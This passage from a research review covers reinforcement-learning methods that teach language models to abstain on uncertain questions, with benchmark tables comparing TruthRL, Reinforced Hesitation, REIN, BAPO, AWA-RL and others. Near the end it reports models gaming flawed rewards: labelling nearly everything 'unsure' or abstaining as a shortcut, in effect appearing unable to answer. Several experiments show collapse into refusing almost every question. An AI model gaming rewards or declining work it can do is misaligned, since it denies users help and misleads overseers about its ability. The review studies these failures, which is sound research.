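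In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In one setting the models answered from memory, and in the other they received retrieved documents, which were up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG and Wikipedia passages for the rest. The prompt always allowed the models to answer "I don't know".

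Besides prompting the untrained model, the comparisons included supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, the same reinforcement learning with a binary reward, and R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question. If all of them were wrong, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" before fine-tuning. The results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval, in percent, were:

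| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 | 5.3 | 53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 0 | 49.3 | 1.4 | 51 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 15.2 | 59 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 | 20.8 | 60 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 | 74 |

In the paper's headline figures, hallucination falls from 43.5% to 19.4% and truthfulness rises from 5.3% to 37.2%. These figures come from this one combination of model and benchmark, and they compare TruthRL with prompting. A comparison with binary-reward training is more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a binary reward made the model more accurate, which accounts for about half of the rise in truthfulness. But it barely reduced wrong answers, so most of the fall in hallucination comes from the ternary reward. Per 100 questions, TruthRL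 gave about 4 fewer correct answers than binary training and 20 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is at least a fifth as bad as a correct one is good.

The pattern was similar across the four benchmarks. With retrieval, Llama's average error rate was 18.8% after TruthRL, compared with 47.7% after binary training and 48.8% after R-Tuning. Without retrieval, its error rate was 20.5% after TruthRL, down from 53.1% with prompting, and the share of correct answers hardly changed (31.0% against 32.1%). Without retrieval, Qwen made slightly fewer errors after R-Tuning than after TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but it gave only about half as many correct answers.

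TruthRL did less well where the models knew little. Its truthfulness score was below 0 on MuSiQue for both models in both settings, and on NaturalQuestions for Qwen without retrieval. A model that followed the 50% rule perfectly would not average below 0, because it could always abstain. For Qwen without retrieval, R-Tuning scored slightly higher than TruthRL on both benchmarks.

Still, the abstentions were selective. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while supervised fine-tuning and binary training gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, make guessing easy. On these, the error rate fell from 39.8% to 16.5% with only 14.6% abstentions, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

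Stronger models improved less. On CRAG, the share of wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 26.4% to 17.3% for Llama3.3-70B. Wei and colleagues report that the 70B model made fewer errors than GPT-5 on average over the four benchmarks (21.0% against 28.3%), but GPT-5 scored higher on truthfulness (36.8% against 29.9%) because it answered more questions correctly.

Training with a fixed penalty can still require an extra model. Answers to factual questions can take many forms, so Wei and colleagues used a large language model to judge them. When they used a simple rule-based checker instead, the trained model abstained on almost everything, and its published scores imply that it answered nothing correctly. The main evaluation used Llama3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge. With two judges from other model families, TruthRL's error rates on CRAG were 18.2% and 20.2%, so the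 main result does not depend on the choice of one judge.

### More elaborate rewards

Wei and colleagues tried several additions to the plain reward, all with Llama on CRAG. One used the 256 sampled responses from R-Tuning to label questions as beyond the model's knowledge, and gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on those. This raised truthfulness from 20.8% to 27.4% with the binary reward, but lowered it from 37.2% to 32.7% with the ternary one. They suggest that the labels became outdated because the responses were sampled before training and the model's knowledge boundary then moved.

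Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding good reasoning as well as correct answers. They combined the two rewards in three ways, and truthfulness ended between 35.6% and 37.0%, no better than without the reasoning reward. They also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, whereas GRPO compares newly generated ones. With one fixed set of pairs, DPO reached a truthfulness of only 6.8%. Rebuilding the pairs after each round raised this to 28.0% in the third round, but it fell to 19.0% in the fourth.

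The test of the abstention reward is less conclusive. Rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 led to truthfulness of 30.8% and 34.7%, both lower than with a reward of 0, which Wei and colleagues take as support for 0. But the truthfulness score gives abstentions 0 and errors −1, so it favors a model trained with those values. With a reward of 0.5, the model gave 50.5% correct and 15.8% wrong answers, compared with 56.6% and 19.4% with a reward of 0. Someone who thinks a wrong answer cancels out two correct ones should prefer the more cautious model trained with 0.5.

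### Warning a model instead of training it

If a model followed instructions about risk, developers could state the penalty in the prompt and skip the training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told eleven models that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximize the expected reward. A control condition mentioned no points. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical examinations) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

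On MedQA, no model abstained on any of the 1,273 questions at any penalty, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 100, even a model with a 6% error rate would lose about 5 points per question on average, while one that always abstained would lose nothing. The models also almost never abstained on GSM8K. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a salary problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest response, then gave a wrong number.

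GPQA was a partial exception. Stating a penalty of 100 raised the abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8% for GPT-4o and from 1.6% to 10.9% for DeepSeek's chat model. Models may respond more readily to a penalty when questions are visibly hard, but these increases are small, given that at this penalty a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

The eleven models, which also include Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, date from 2024 to mid-2025. The results are weak evidence about models released since, and other tests had more mixed results even for models of that period. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which frontier models did refuse more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximize their reward. They chose better when the experiment split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the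 expected value. In a 2026 experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the instructions set the answer threshold at only 10%.

The same model thus never abstained in one test and abstained far too often in another. In other experiments that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews, the wording of the prompt, such as an instruction to abstain, changed behavior more than the size of the penalty did. Mohamadi and colleagues' term "penalty-blind" is therefore too strong as a general description, but their practical conclusion that prompts alone don't give dependable control fits both kinds of result.

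### One model for each penalty

Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues' alternative to prompting, trains a separate model for each penalty λ. Their most controlled experiment uses Knights & Knaves puzzles, in which every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants. About a third of the puzzles were logically harder than the rest. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so larger penalties produce larger updates.

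With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for every penalty of 1 or more, but their figures for λ = 1 (77.5% correct answers and 19.5% abstentions) leave about 3% wrong answers, which is still a large reduction from 15%. At λ = 10, more than 99% of the answers given were correct, and at λ = 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

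The models may have learned to abstain on puzzles they could not finish in the allotted space, as well as on those they were likely to get wrong. Training cut responses off at 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and penalized an unfinished response even more than a wrong answer. The untrained model hit that limit on 90% of the hard puzzles. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% of the explanations mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long".

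The same researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Their results, in percent, were:

| λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors while reducing correct answers by less than one per 100 problems. About a quarter of the drop in errors came from better formatting, since malformed responses count as wrong and their share fell from 1.6% to 0.2%. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the version of each model by its reward on the same 2,538 problems they used for these results, and they acknowledge that a separate test set would have been cleaner.

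One test of whether the cautious models abstained on the right problems is how often the λ = 0 model answered those problems correctly. On the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model mostly declined, the λ = 0 model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On the problems that the λ = 10 model mostly declined, it was right 75.2% of the time, so most of the λ = 10 model's abstentions gave up a correct answer, but abstaining on those problems was still the better choice at a penalty of 10.

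If each penalty produces a model suited to it, the model trained at a given penalty should score best when grading uses that penalty. This held approximately on Knights & Knaves. The λ = 0 model averaged 0.84 points when there was no penalty for errors. With a penalty of 20 per error, it averaged −2.36, while the λ = 10 model averaged 0.56. On MATH, the matching model scored best at three of the five penalties, and a model trained at a neighboring penalty scored slightly higher at the other two. No single model was best at every penalty, which is what Mohamadi and colleagues mean by a frontier of models.

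### Combining cautious and bold models

A developer who has trained the whole family of models can use it as a cascade. The system tries the models from most to least cautious (λ = 10, 5, 2, 1, 0) and returns the first answer that isn't an abstention. The first model usually answers easy questions, so the average number of queries stays low. On Knights & Knaves, the cascade answered 88.1% of puzzles correctly with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

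On MATH, the cascade gave 90.0% correct and 10.0% wrong answers with an average of 1.58 queries. A majority vote over 16 responses from the λ = 0 model did slightly better, with 91.1% correct and 8.9% wrong, but needed about ten times as many queries. The last model in the cascade raises the error rate because it almost never abstains. Without that model, 88.5% of the answers are correct and 6.9% are wrong.

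That shorter cascade is the fairer test of whether combining models helps, and its advantage is small. With a single query, the λ = 1 model alone gives 87.6% correct and 6.3% wrong answers. The cascade adds about 0.9 correct and 0.6 wrong answers per 100 problems, and it requires four trained models. The savings compared with majority voting are real, but on MATH one moderately cautious model provides most of the benefit.

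Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking a single model again whenever it abstained, since a second attempt may follow a different line of reasoning. With up to 64 attempts, the λ = 1 model's share of correct answers on Knights & Knaves rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while its share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. Each retry gives a model that has abstained another chance to answer wrongly, so the limit on attempts is a second way to control caution, besides λ.

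### Varying the reward for abstention

Another way to adjust caution is to fix the reward for errors at −1 and change the reward for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did this with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. If r is the abstention reward, answering pays when the probability of being correct exceeds (1 + r)/2, which corresponds to an error penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). They trained with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance examinations, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The results, in percent, were:

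| Abstention reward | Equivalent λ | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the fifth option | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

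The table doesn't support a common range of rewards for Granite and Qwen, though Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, consistently reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. They favored −0.25 for Granite and 0.3 for Qwen. But Granite abstained on every question at 0.3, and at −0.25 Qwen gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones than before training, when it could already abstain.

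The strongest result is Qwen's at 0.3, where the error rate fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but the share of correct answers also dropped by 17 points, a substantial loss. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be noise. Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstentions between −0.25 and 0 is far too large to be noise, and it shows how sharply a small model can react to a modest change in the reward.

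On MATH, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training (0.03% of the time), so reinforcement learning had practically no abstentions to reward. With r = −0.25, its accuracy rose to 66%, but it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and followed this with reinforcement learning at r = −0.5. This model abstained on 39% of problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. It made half as many errors as the untrained model, but per 100 problems it gave 31 fewer correct answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

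Fine-tuning on "I don't know" for the questions Granite had got wrong worked even less well, with 21% correct and 34% wrong answers. Jha and colleagues suspect that this training set contained too many abstentions, around 60%, for the model to recover. A fixed penalty may need no labels if a model already abstains sometimes, but a model that never abstains must first learn to do so some other way.

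### Choosing the penalty in advance

The main objection to a fixed penalty, raised by He and colleagues, is that each λ gives only one operating point, so a developer who picks λ = 1 for a homework assistant can't adapt the same model to medical advice by changing a setting.

Mohamadi and colleagues train several models with different penalties and choose among them according to how serious errors are in each application. This is practical for a small model. Their five medical question-answering models, based on Qwen3-1.7B, each took between 21.5 and 33 GPU-hours to train. Training several models would be much harder to justify if each were hundreds of times larger. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to cover several penalties with one model by stating λ in the prompt during training, but this had only a weak effect on the model's behavior, and they recommend separate models for now.

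A developer who knows exactly how harmful an error is still can't tell from λ how reliable the model will be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model estimates its own chance of success accurately. Reliability also depends on the questions. With λ = 1, selective accuracy was 93% on MATH in the Reinforced Hesitation experiments, 74% on CRAG for TruthRL with Llama and retrieval, and 59% on MedMCQA for the medical model. Raising λ to 5 brought the medical model to 87%, but it answered only 7% of the questions. At λ = 10 it abstained on nearly all of them, so none of the penalties tested gave a usable medical model with 90% selective accuracy.

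## Rewarding abstention according to what the model can solve

With a fixed penalty, "I don't know" earns the same reward on every question. Some researchers argue that abstaining should earn credit only on questions the model can't solve, so the reward for it should depend on how often the model solves each question.

The best reason to tie the abstention reward to what the model can solve is that a fixed reward ignores information available during training. The algorithm can sample several answers to a question and check them all. If every answer is wrong, abstaining would have prevented an error without losing a correct answer. If seven out of eight are right, abstaining would probably have lost a correct answer. A fixed reward treats both abstentions the same, so a developer who raises it to reduce errors on hard questions also encourages the model to decline easy ones. This matters most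 early in training, when the model still fails on many questions it could learn to solve. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and only 0.05 for an abstention. Without preparatory training, the model ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions.

A fixed abstention reward takes some account of ability, because guessing earns less on hard questions than on easy ones. Ability-based rewards widen that difference. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns 1 − q, where q is the probability of answering correctly. On average, answering then earns 2q − 1 more than abstaining, compared with q − 0.5 more if an abstention always earns 0.5. Both rules set the answer threshold at 0.5, but the ability-based rule doubles the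 advantage of the better choice. Other ability-based rules also move the threshold, sometimes by a lot.

### RLKF: preferences built from the model's own results

An early version of the idea is Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF), which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, built on ordinary training from human preferences. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question several times, and a checker marks the answers.
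2. The marks determine a pair of responses, with one ranked above the other. If all the answers are correct, the pair ranks a correct answer above a refusal. If only some are correct, it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. If none are, it ranks a refusal above a wrong answer.
3. A reward model that has already learned general preferences for helpful responses trains on these pairs.
4. PPO trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

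For questions without an answer key, RLKF uses agreement among the sampled answers. The pair ranks answering above refusing if more than half of the answers agree, and refusing above answering if fewer than half do. For questions with an answer key, if the model gets some samples right and others wrong, RLKF produces the same kind of pair whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. These pairs contain no refusal, so the reward model doesn't learn from them how low the chance of success must be to justify refusing.

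Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on synthetic arithmetic problems and GSM8K. The arithmetic results, in percent, were:

| | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no system prompt | 36.1 | 4.5 | 59.4 | 37.8 |
| PPO with a +1/0/−1 reward | 27.6 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| RLKF | 31.9 | 56.2 | 11.9 | 72.8 |

RLKF gave more correct answers than the ternary reward and about a third as many wrong ones. It also taught the model to refuse harder problems more often. The untrained model, when prompted to be careful, refused at similar rates across all types of problem, whereas the trained model refused less often on addition, subtraction and short numbers and more often on multiplication and division. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model. In TruthRL's experiments, by contrast, adding knowledge labels to a ternary reward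 lowered its score. On GSM8K, RLKF also reduced correct answers from 24.6% to 17.0%.

To compare models, Xu and colleagues define a reliability score that gives more weight to avoiding errors when a model answers often and more weight to accuracy when it refuses often. If C is the share of correct answers and a is the coverage, their formula simplifies to

reliability = C + a(1 − a).

The second term is largest when the model answers exactly half the questions. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly scores 0.54. If it answers another 10% incorrectly instead of refusing, its score rises to 0.55. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) also criticizes the score for encouraging hallucination. Selective accuracy and the share of correct answers are therefore safer measures of RLKF's results.

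### Estimating ability during training

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question, so later methods could use those responses to estimate the model's ability and update the estimate throughout training. An and Xu's method, FISCORE, bases its estimate on how many of the answers agree. The model gives ten answers to a question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure". A separate language model places two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The model earns a confidence reward for labeling an answer "sure" if its cluster contains at least five answers, or "unsure" if the cluster is smaller. The system treats an unsure answer as an abstention.

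FISCORE therefore evaluates individual answers, whereas earlier methods evaluated each question as a whole. If six answers agree and four are scattered, it rewards confidence in the six and doubt in the four. But six identical wrong answers would also earn the reward for "sure". A separate reward for correct answers encourages the model to find the right one, but it doesn't change the incentive to label wrong answers "sure" when they agree.

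An and Xu trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Pararel, a set of factual fill-in-the-blank questions, and tested them on three other sets. They mainly compared FISCORE with GRPO training that used one uncertainty score per question. On TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, Llama answered 61.7% correctly after FISCORE and 47.3% after the comparison method, down from 68.4% before training. With both models, FISCORE also scored higher on all three sets on a combined measure of answering questions the original model could answer and abstaining on the rest. On Pararel, the comparison method did slightly better with Qwen.

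*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses correctness instead of agreement. It starts from TruthRL's ternary reward, under which the average reward for an attempt is 2p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the share of a group's attempts that are correct. It then sets the reward for abstaining to the negative of that average, 1 − 2p̂.

Using that value directly as the reward raises the group's mean reward on a hard question, so the rare correct answer gets a smaller advantage. Average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL's reward. TIAR therefore leaves the rewards unchanged, calculates the usual GRPO advantages, and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention.

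Suppose a group has eight attempts and one abstention. What the abstention earns depends on how many of the eight attempts are correct:

| Correct attempts | p̂ | Usual advantage of the abstention | TIAR's adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | +2.83 | +1.00 | +3.83 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | +0.24 | +0.25 | +0.49 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −1.75 |

The adjustment strengthens the usual update but never reverses it, because both numbers change sign when half the attempts are correct. Pan and colleagues object that the ternary reward fixes the answer threshold at 50%, but TIAR keeps the same threshold.

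The measured benefit is also small. On AbstentionBench, which includes many unanswerable questions, TIAR scored higher on abstention than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 question sets, about what chance would produce. Its accuracy was higher on 11 of 24. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but the discussion of the results lists only one for Llama and two for Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run. Performance collapsed when Pan and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, but not when they multiplied it by 0, 0.5 or 1, which may mean that runs vary a lot by chance.

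### One correct answer or a majority?

When three of eight attempts are correct, TIAR favors abstaining because most failed. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) would penalize abstaining, because even one correct attempt suggests that the model can solve the question. The paper distinguishes slips in reasoning, which another attempt might avoid, from missing knowledge, which more reasoning can't supply.

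REIN trains the model to reason towards a draft answer, write a reflection on whether the draft is correct, and then give a final answer or say "I don't know". It samples 16 such responses per question and combines two main signals with rewards for correct answers and format:

- The reflection earns +1 if its verdict on the draft is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- An abstention earns +1 if none of the 16 final answers is correct and −1 if at least one is. A correct answer earns +1, and a wrong one earns 0.

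REIN gives the correctness reward a weight of 8 and the abstention signal a weight of 4. If the correctness reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a correct answer earns 12, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention either 4 or −4. When the other 15 responses are all attempts, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once q exceeds about 4%. REIN therefore mainly discourages attempts at questions that the model almost never solves.

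Averaged over Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks, selective accuracy was 78.7% at 90.5% coverage. The high coverage is consistent with rewarding abstention according to what the model can solve. Selective accuracy was 14 points higher than in the untrained models, but some of the gain comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. On GSM8K with Qwen, adding the abstention signal to GRPO raised selective accuracy from 84.8% to 90.2% and lowered coverage from 99.8% to 93.5%, with only 0.3 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. In the same comparison, the reflection signal did little for selective accuracy, but it made the model less likely to endorse wrong drafts in its reflections.

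Qwen abstained mostly after wrong drafts, but after only a minority of them. Across the four benchmarks, it produced 2,454 correct drafts and abstained after only 33. Of its 747 wrong drafts, it corrected 82, abstained after 210 and still gave a wrong final answer after 455.

### When the evidence may be missing

A search agent, a model that looks up information before answering, can fail because it reasons badly or because it never finds the evidence, so what it can solve depends partly on the search results. The *Search-R1* method trains such agents by rewarding answers that match a reference. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B this way cut its abstention rate from 47% to between 3% and 14% on questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted.

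In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) first tried giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 whenever no response in the group was correct. The model began to use abstention as a shortcut on difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than under a reward for correctness alone. BAPO therefore controls when this reward applies.

At first, the abstention reward is off unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses. It switches on once accuracy on a validation set has not improved for five steps. The algorithm then samples up to two more groups when a question has produced neither a correct answer nor an abstention. It still withholds the reward if the number of different answers is at least half the group size, since this variety suggests that the model is exploring.

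With these controls, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 44.8% of questions correctly and abstained on 16.8%. Without the controls on timing and variety, it answered 37.8% correctly and abstained on 35.2%. When every abstention received a reward of 0.5 regardless of the other responses, it answered 30.6% correctly and abstained on 53.1%. The 5% floor was also necessary. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the model stopped abstaining in the first stage and then, like Granite on MATH, had practically no abstentions for the reward to reinforce.

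At 7 billion parameters, BAPO gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and one fewer correct answer per 100 questions than GRPO with a correctness reward, averaged over four benchmarks. A general increase in caution would probably lose many more correct answers for the same reduction in wrong ones. Still, some of the questions BAPO declined were within reach, since the GRPO model solved about 23% of them when given five attempts.

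Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, estimates the model's ability before abstention training begins. A version of the model that doesn't abstain answers the training questions, and q is its success rate on each question, with a minimum of 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − q^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, success rates of 0, 3/8 and 7/8 give abstention rewards of about 0.45, 0.18 and 0.03. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.2 lowers the answer threshold from 0.5 to about 0.25, which gives the model more incentive to attempt difficult searches.

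AWA-RL then adjusts the reward for abstaining after each batch, lowering it if the model abstains more often than expected from the success rates and raising it if the model abstains less often. This resembles the Lagrange multiplier in a soft constraint, except that it steers the model towards an expected abstention rate instead of a required reliability.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that had first learned to search from examples, and tested them on three sets of questions that require several facts. The results, in percent, were:

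| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention earns 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Abstention earns a fixed 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Abstention earns a fixed 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 30.6 | 21.0 |

Compared with no reward for abstaining, AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 raised selective accuracy from 55.9% to 66.2%. The comparison with a fixed reward of 0.2 is a better test of the value of estimating ability. AWA-RL gave about four more correct answers per 100 questions than the fixed reward, with almost the same number of errors. At the more cautious settings in the last two rows, it gave 1.5 more correct answers but also 1.7 more wrong ones, so its advantage was much less clear. A fixed reward between 0 and 0.2 might also have narrowed the gap at the milder setting.

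Without the preparatory examples, the model trained with a fixed reward of 0.05 answered nothing correctly, while the one trained with AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 answered 45.9% correctly and abstained on 24.6%. But AWA-RL differs from a fixed reward both in its estimates for each question and in its adjustment for each batch. The batch adjustment could prevent a collapse even if the estimates were poor, so this comparison can't show how much the estimates contribute.

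### Problems with the estimate

A few samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model can solve a question. Huang and colleagues calculate that if eight independent answers are all wrong, the model's true success rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Sixteen failures lower this limit to 17%, and 64 lower it to 4.6%. A question that the model solves 20% of the time will produce eight failures in a row about one time in six. A rule that rewards abstention only when every answer is wrong will then treat the question as unsolvable.

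REIN's rule can also make the opposite error. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random is almost certain to be right at least once in 16 attempts, so the rule would penalize abstention even though the model was right only by chance. Huang and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, where lucky guesses are rare, so their experiments don't test this case.

More samples help. When Huang and colleagues increased the group size from 4 to 16, REIN's selective accuracy rose from 87.3% to 90.6% on GSM8K and from 56.5% to 61.4% on MATH. Liu and colleagues found that resampling helped BAPO, with little further gain after two extra groups, and An and Xu found little improvement beyond ten samples. The methods differ in how much extra computation they need. TIAR reuses the group that GRPO already samples, BAPO sometimes samples more, and AWA-RL needs a separate pass through the training questions.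 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but consider the better estimate worth it.

Estimates made before training can also become outdated, as Wei and colleagues suspected of their knowledge labels. AWA-RL's batch adjustment responds to changes in how often the model abstains, but it bases the expected rate on success rates measured before training. If the model improves and rightly abstains less, the adjustment raises the reward for abstaining and pushes the model to abstain more again. Methods that estimate ability from the current group don't have this problem.

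Rewarding abstention according to what the model can solve has a different weakness, because the model's behavior during training determines whether it appears able to solve a question. Under REIN's weights, consider a question with a 20% chance of success. If the other 15 responses in the group are attempts, another attempt earns 2.4 on average and an abstention about −3.7. If the other 15 are abstentions, an attempt still earns 2.4, but an abstention earns 4 because the group then contains no correct answer. Once the model has come to abstain on this question, the reward therefore reinforces abstention, even though an attempt would earn more than an abstention if the other responses were attempts. REIN's high coverage suggests that this didn't happen widely in its experiments, which began with supervised training and gave correct answers a large reward.

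An and Xu provide the most direct evidence that a model can gain reward by appearing unable to answer. When they removed FISCORE's reward for correct answers, the model labelled almost everything "unsure", because wrong answers with little agreement received the full confidence reward. Restoring the accuracy reward fixed this, and weights above 1 worked best. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, the model learned to abstain as a shortcut. In both cases the model learned to exploit a flawed reward, but neither study tests whether it still has the ability and would show it under a different prompt.

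AWA-RL is less exposed to this problem because it measures success rates before abstention training, so failures during that training can't change them. Measuring ability during training would keep the estimate current but would also let the model influence it.

Rewards based on a model's ability can have unwelcome effects even when the estimate of that ability is accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that such rewards may lead a model to decline more questions about minority cultures or in languages with little training data, since models tend to know less in these areas.

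### What reinforcement learning adds

Supervised fine-tuning can also take a model's ability into account. *High Accuracy, Less Talk* (Franzmeyer et al., 2025) introduced HALT, which splits a model's responses into fragments, such as single facts or steps in a solution, and checks each one. It removes wrong fragments or replaces them with "Unsure from here", then fine-tunes the model on the edited responses. This avoids the feedback problem above because the model can't change its training examples by failing or abstaining.

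These papers compare reinforcement learning with supervised methods simpler than HALT, but the results suggest two advantages for reinforcement learning. First, the model can keep improving its answers while it learns to abstain. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct responses, and on "I don't know" for questions where all eight attempts had failed, a rule close to BAPO's. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the fine-tuned model answered 22% of questions correctly, compared with 51% for BAPO, and its selective accuracy was also lower (52% against 58%).

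Second, abstention learned through reinforcement learning seems to transfer better to new kinds of questions. Xu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning improved reliability on arithmetic but made the model refuse almost every GSM8K question. An and Xu compared the two methods using the same uncertainty-based training data. On Pararel, supervised training gave Llama the higher combined score, 76.6 against 73.9. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning scored higher, 65.0 against 47.7, and gave about twice as many correct answers.

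HALT can keep the correct part of an answer, which is an advantage over the rewards in this section. Those rewards assess a response as a whole, so a model that knows the first four steps of a solution but not the fifth has to attempt the complete answer or abstain. HALT's training examples match what the user needs more closely than a single reward for "I don't know" when a partial answer is useful, as in a biography or a medical explanation.

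## Training a confidence report and setting the threshold afterwards

All the methods so far build a decision about risk into training. A developer can instead train the model to answer every question and state the probability that its answer is correct. Whoever deploys the model then chooses a threshold, and software hides or flags answers whose stated probability falls below it.

If the stated probabilities are accurate, one trained model can be used at every level of risk. A homework service can set the threshold at 0.5 and a medical service at 0.95, whereas Reinforced Hesitation would need two models. Nobody has to know how harmful an error is until the model is in use. In the five-question example used for the soft constraint, a threshold of 0.6 lets the model answer four questions with a selective accuracy of 0.825, without any multiplier. If some questions became harder, the developer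 could raise the threshold instead of retraining. A hospital could pass answers below the threshold to a doctor, along with their stated probabilities. Because the model never abstains, this training should also avoid abstention collapse.

An inaccurate confidence report can do more harm than none. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, from MIT EECS, argues that a model that claims 95% certainty but is right half the time is worse than one that is merely wrong, because nothing prompts the user to check. Training therefore needs to reward accurate confidence reports.

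### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a suitable score in 1950 for weather forecasts. If c is the stated probability and v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is (v − c)², and lower is better. For an answer with a probability q of being correct, the expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c = q. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Deliberative Searcher's continuous reward, which uses the absolute difference |v − c|, is not a proper scoring rule.

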